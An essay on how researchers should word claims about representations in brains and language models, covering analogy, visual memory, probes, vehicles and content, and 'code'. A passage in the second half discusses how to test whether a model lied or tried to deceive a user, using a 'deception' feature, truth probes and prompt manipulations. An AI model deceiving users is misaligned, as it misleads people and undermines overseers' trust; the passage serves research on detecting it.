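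Two things that share many properties may not share another. Nineteenth-century physicists wrongly inferred that light waves travel through a medium because sound and water waves do. Hesse thought that an argument from analogy is strong when the known similarities are causally related to the new property. *The Material Theory of Induction*, a book on scientific reasoning, questions whether any general rule separates good analogies from bad ones and proposes that each inference needs a specific fact to support it. The argument from scanning times is incomplete by either standard. A path on paper has a real length that causes the delay, and researchers would have to show that something in the head does too.

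### Memories "held in mind"

An analogy can also influence which data researchers collect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* warns that a misleading analogy can become entrenched when people produce data that conform to it. *Noisy and hierarchical visual memory across time scales*, by Brady, Robinson and Williams, describes a similar problem in research on visual memory. People say that they "hold" things in mind, as they hold an object in the hand. According to the paper, this wording led researchers towards theories in which a person either remembers a whole object perfectly or loses it completely.

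The usual test made such theories look better than they were. Participants saw several coloured shapes, waited briefly, and then said whether one had changed. An answer of "change" or "no change" gives little information about how precise a memory is.

A simplified two-choice test shows the problem. Suppose a person sees a colour from a 360-degree colour wheel and later has to choose between it and the opposite colour. If she remembers half the colours perfectly and guesses the rest, she will be right 75 per cent of the time. If she remembers every colour with an error of up to 120 degrees in either direction, all errors being equally likely, she will also be right 75 per cent of the time, because she chooses correctly whenever the error is below 90 degrees. The two kinds of memory give different results if she has to point to the colour on the wheel instead. With the first kind, half of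 her answers are exactly right and the others fall anywhere on the wheel. With the second, her errors are spread evenly but never exceed 120 degrees.

In experiments where people point to a colour they remember, errors grow with the number of items and the length of the delay, and shrink when people have longer to study the items. Memories also affect one another. People who see many slightly different reds remember each as closer to the average red than it was, but if they see only a few, they may remember them as more different than they were. We can use Hesse's terms to sort the analogy piece by piece.

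| An object in the hand | A visual memory | Part of the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| A person can hold only a few | People remember each item less precisely when there are more | Positive, in a loose sense |
| It is either in the hand or not | Precision varies continuously | Negative |
| Its colour does not depend on what else is in the hand | Similar colours draw together or push apart in memory | Negative |
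| A person can drop it and have nothing left | Researchers disagree about whether this happens | Neutral |

The last row separates two current kinds of theory. In hybrid models, memories vary in precision, but people also lose some items completely and then guess. Brady and colleagues argue that noise alone explains the data as well or better, including the finding that people know very little about the fifth or sixth item in a display. They also say that hybrid models are not good at predicting how errors change with the number of items.

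Brady and colleagues' replacement is also an analogy. It compares visual memory to the visual system, where many noisy cells respond to each feature and later areas represent more complex things than earlier ones. It draws on better-understood machinery, but it also leaves something undecided. They regard working memory as "activated" long-term memory, and they admit that researchers use "activation" both for the strength of a memory and for changes in nerve activity. Part of their evidence that the two kinds of memory share representations is that a model with a single parameter fits the errors in both. This shows that the memories get worse in the same way, which could also happen if they used different codes.

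### Five questions

Hesse's terms deal with the analogy in a claim, but a claim can also be vague about the state itself. Five questions, which combine points from different authors, help to make the claim precise.

1. What does the state represent, and as what? Pylyshyn's definition of content requires both parts. For a disc in Othello-GPT, "black" and "mine" are different answers.
2. In which code, and at which site? Anderson showed why behaviour alone rarely settles the code, and Williams and colleagues treat the search for vehicles as a research question of its own. A site might be area V1 or layer 5.
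3. Which reader recovered the content? Shirakawa and colleagues' tests with brain scans and Li and colleagues' tests with activations show how much a reader can add.
4. Does the system itself use it? Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein press this question about brains, and the philosopher Jacqueline Harding has turned it into advice for research on language models.
5. Which parts of the analogy does the writer mean? This is Hesse's contribution.

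"Unknown" is an acceptable answer to any of these questions. A researcher who has only decoded a tilt can report that without taking a position on the code.

The questions about content and use are hard to answer separately. Williams and colleagues report Harding's criticism of iterative null space projection, a method in which researchers fit a linear probe for some content, erase the direction it uses, and repeat this until linear probes can no longer recover the content. If the model then does worse at a task, that is evidence that it was using the content. But if the content is "this sentence is a question", and most questions in the data are short, the erased directions may also have carried information about length. The experiment shows that the model used something in those directions, but not whether it used the information about questions or about length.

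Changing a model's output by inserting a state does not establish what that state represents to the model. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) words his claim accordingly in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*. He translated the activations that one small language model produced for a question and inserted them into another model as it wrote. For one of three pairs of models, the resulting text was closer to the right question than to any of 19 others in 23 per cent of 30 trials, compared with none when he inserted the activations for a different question. But when the question was how many wheels a bicycle has, the second model wrote about the number of legs on animals. He therefore claims to have transferred a vehicle and "not meaning". Even for that claim the evidence is weak, since the effect is small and did not appear in the other two pairs.

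### Three sentences rewritten

After a decoder recovers the remembered tilt of a grating from a patient's brain scan, someone might write, "The patient's brain contains a picture of the grating." Each claim in the next table needs more evidence than the one above it.

| Claim | Evidence that would earn it |
|---|---|
| While the patient remembered a grating, activity in V1 contained information about its tilt | A decoder recovers the tilt on new trials, and eye movements do not explain its success |
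| The activity formed a line at the remembered angle on V1's map of the retina | Researchers measure where each voxel's receptive field lies, and the line follows the tilt even when the grating's edges would produce a different line |
| Her brain used the position of this activity to remember the tilt | Extra activity beside one end of the line shifts her answer in the direction that its position predicts |
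| Her brain contained a picture of the grating | A decoder also recovers the number and spacing of the stripes, and a change at one place on the map changes what she remembers at the matching place in the grating |

Duan and Curtis's results support the second claim for their participants, but a claim about one patient needs data from that patient. Their results count against the last claim in the task they studied, because they found a line without stripes. Even if researchers had enough evidence for the last claim, "picture" would mean only that the activity is laid out like the grating and that the brain uses the layout. It would not mean that the patient has a vivid experience, or that anything in her brain looks at the pattern.

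The probe results for Llama-2 support the claim that "a linear probe can estimate the coordinates of places from Llama-2's activations for their names, largely because the activations indicate the country." This is more modest than "the model has a map of the world", which a writer might base on a similar probe.

The claim that the model has a single system of coordinates lacks support, because Barenholtz's probes failed on continents missing from their training data. To support the claim that the model uses coordinates, researchers would need to show that editing the latitude in its activations changes its answers about what lies further north. The word "map" also suggests that the model can work out relations it has never read about. Researchers could test this by teaching it about an invented town 50 kilometres north of Lyon and asking for the direction from there to Turin, Paris and Geneva.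 If the answers are right and agree with one another, and if moving the town in the activations changes all of them together, "map" fairly describes how the model represents that region, though it doesn't imply a flat layout inside the model.

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has a feature labelled "deception", and the feature was active while a model wrote an answer. The safest wording is "A feature labelled 'deception' was active while the model wrote the answer." "The model was thinking about deception" is ambiguous, because it can mean either that deception was the topic or that the model planned to deceive. The feature may have been active because the user asked for the plot of a spy novel.

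To say that the model represented deception, researchers would have to show that "deception" describes the feature better than close rivals such as secrecy, crime or fiction. They could test the feature on texts that contain only one of these, and check that it also responds to deception in texts that never use the word. They would then need to intervene on the feature to show that it affected the answer.

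None of this would show that the model meant to deceive anyone. Williams and colleagues point out that one can have different attitudes toward the same content. Believing that a house is on fire is different from intending to set it on fire, although both are about the same event. Philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone to form a false belief, and lying as asserting something that one does not believe. A footballer can deceive an opponent with a feint, without saying anything. Someone who tells a joke, plays a role or makes a mistake can say something false without lying.

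A claim that a model lied needs evidence of something like a belief that conflicts with its statement. Azaria and Mitchell, and separately Burns and colleagues, found that probes could decode from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Azaria and Mitchell called this the model's "internal belief". Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes generalised poorly, and argued that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it in a way that fits its content. Marks and Tegmark responded with new datasets and interventions. Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four criteria for beliefs in language models, which a state can satisfy to varying degrees. On their view, it is more useful to say how belief-like a state is than to say that the model believes something.

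A claim that the model was trying to deceive also needs evidence of something like an aim. Suppose it gives a user a false answer. Researchers could change what the prompt says the user knows, so that the same answer would no longer fool her. If the model switches to a different falsehood that would fool her, it is adjusting its answer to what she will believe. If it repeats the first answer, it may be mistaken. A model playing a con artist in a story could also pass this test, so researchers would have to rule out role play separately.

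Some researchers define deception by its results, so that a model deceives if it keeps giving answers that predictably mislead people, whatever happens inside it. This makes a claim of deception easier to test, but an active feature inside the model is no longer evidence for it.

"Thinking about" can also suggest that the model knows what its internal state represents. In experiments at Anthropic, Lindsey inserted patterns into a model's activations to see whether the model would notice. According to Williams and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald argue that the results show only that the model can notice that something has changed, not that it has direct access to what the inserted state represents.

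### Finding a vehicle by guessing its content

The five questions assume that researchers can ask what a state represents separately from which state it is. The philosopher Frances Egan separates the two questions especially sharply in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). Mace and Roskies argue in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that this separation cannot work.

As Mace and Roskies describe her view, Egan thinks that vehicles are real but that contents are a "gloss" that scientists add for their own purposes. The nine-bit record of a square illustrates this. One rule assigns 0 or 1 to the voltages in a memory chip, and so picks out the vehicles. Another rule treats the first three digits as a number, so that what the chip does to them counts as adding one. For Egan, the scientific theory ends there. The gloss adds that the number is the column of a square on a grid. The gloss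 is useful because it connects the computation to the task people want to explain, but the theory does not depend on it.

Mace and Roskies reply that nothing in a brain marks which of its features are vehicles. To find a vehicle, researchers look for a signal that varies with something in the experiment, such as the tilt of a grating. They provisionally take the signal to represent the tilt, test this, and revise both their choice of signal and the content they assign to it. Suppose a cell fires five times in a tenth of a second for either of two tilts, in a burst for one and at regular intervals for the other. Counting the spikes will not reveal this difference, but a researcher looking for information about tilt may find it in the timing and conclude that the vehicle is a temporal pattern rather than a firing rate. Mace and Roskies conclude that a theory cannot treat the vehicles as real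 while leaving out the contents that researchers used to identify them.

The history of Othello-GPT supports their description of research. Changing the labels for the discs from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours" led researchers to a different vehicle, that is, a different internal state that carries the content.

But content can help people find a vehicle without being part of what makes it a vehicle. *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* says that psychologists tell vehicles apart by the properties that the system's own mechanisms are sensitive to. In the example of the two spike patterns, researchers could check whether the receiving cells respond differently to a burst and to regular firing. If the cells do, the patterns are different for them, and researchers can describe that difference without mentioning tilt.

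One brain area becomes more active when people consciously see a face. The philosopher Robert Rupert suggested that the extra activity may consist of more representations of the face. The paper applies the same standard here and objects that the active cells are separate vehicles only if some process treats them differently. Otherwise they are physical parts that do the same job.

Mace and Roskies could answer that every cell is sensitive to countless properties of its input, and that researchers choose which ones matter by asking what task the brain is doing. But they admit that a finished theory might describe everything in purely causal terms. So vehicle and content are still distinct, but researchers can't find all the vehicles first and add the contents later. They should therefore report which content they were looking for when they identified a vehicle, and look again if they change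 their minds about the content.

The paper on vehicles also raises a problem for the phrase "represented as". Lois Lane thinks about the same man when she thinks of Superman and of Clark Kent, but the two thoughts lead her to do different things. The paper explains this by saying that she has two vehicles with the same content. The difference between thinking of Venus as the morning star and as the evening star could also be a difference of vehicle. Whether the difference is in vehicle or content, a claim has to report it because it affects behaviour.

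### When the structure of the code fixes the content

Another objection comes from theories of structural representation, which hold that an internal state represents something partly because relations within the system match relations in the world. Williams and colleagues name Robert Cummins, Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, and Nicholas Shea among the philosophers who have developed these theories. If such a theory is right, code and content are not independent, because changing the structure of the code can change what it represents.

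In the grid, column 2 is numbered 010 and column 3 is numbered 011, so adding one moves a square to the right. Suppose somebody shuffles the numbers, so that column 2 becomes 110 and column 3 becomes 001. Each column still has its own number, but adding one no longer moves a square to the next column. According to a structural theory, the order of the original numbers represents the order of the columns, but the order of the shuffled numbers does not.

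A program could still move the square correctly if it had a list that gave the next column's number for each column. The order of the columns would then be in the list and in the way the program uses it. On a structural theory, two codes can therefore have the same content as long as each system keeps the relevant relations somewhere. Anderson's mimicry argument similarly requires the rival theory to translate the processes as well as the states.

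Structure alone also fits too many things, such as both lengths and towns along a road, so Shea requires that the system exploit the match to do its task. Cummins puts more weight on structure, but distinguishes what a representation fits because of its structure from its target, which is what the system applies it to. If someone uses a city map in the wrong city, the map's structure is unchanged but its target is wrong. Iwan Williams applies a view like Shea's to language models and argues that a match between activations and the world is not enough unless it helps explain how the model succeeds.

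Code and content cannot always vary independently. For map-like representations, researchers may have to describe some of the code to say what the content is. But they still have to say which relations in the code match relations in the thing represented, and show that the system uses them.

### Is "code" the right word for brains?

In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019), the neuroscientist Romain Brette argues that the word "code" is itself a misleading analogy. He raises three problems with it.

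When neuroscientists say that a cell encodes tilt, they usually mean that its firing varied with tilt while they kept other things constant. A cell might fire 20 times a second for a low-contrast vertical grating and also for a higher-contrast one at another angle, so its firing rate indicates the tilt only to someone who knows the contrast. The usual reply is that the brain can combine the firing of many cells. If higher contrast doubles the firing of two cells that prefer different tilts, the ratio between them still depends only on the tilt. This works for contrast, but many other things vary outside the laboratory, and researchers have to show that the ratio still indicates tilt when they do.

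Brette also objects that a code is informative only to someone who knows what its symbols stand for. The experimenter knows which grating was on the screen, but the brain has only its own signals and the effects of its actions. He adds that a set of separate responses cannot represent relations between things. Theories of structural representation partly answer these objections by locating content in relations among states and in how the system uses them, neither of which requires an inner codebook. This answer supports Brette's criticism of simple correlations more than it refutes it.

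His last objection is that the word "code" suggests a message traveling from a sender to a receiver, which is not how spikes cause their effects. Spikes are events that affect other cells at particular moments, and those cells send signals back, so a brain has no single point at which a message arrives. The objection is weaker for a language model producing one token, because its activations pass through the layers in a fixed order. Even there, no layer has to decipher a message before it can use the activations.

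Researchers can also use "code" in the more modest sense of a system of forms. In Hesse's terms, the positive analogy with Morse code is then that the states differ systematically and something in the system responds to the differences. The negative analogy includes the codebook and the reader who understands it. Whether a pattern keeps its meaning from one situation to another belongs to the neutral analogy until somebody tests it. Researchers who have shown only that a cell's firing changes with the angle of a grating can write that the firing "varies with tilt under these conditions" and keep "encodes" for cases where they have also shown that the brain uses the difference.
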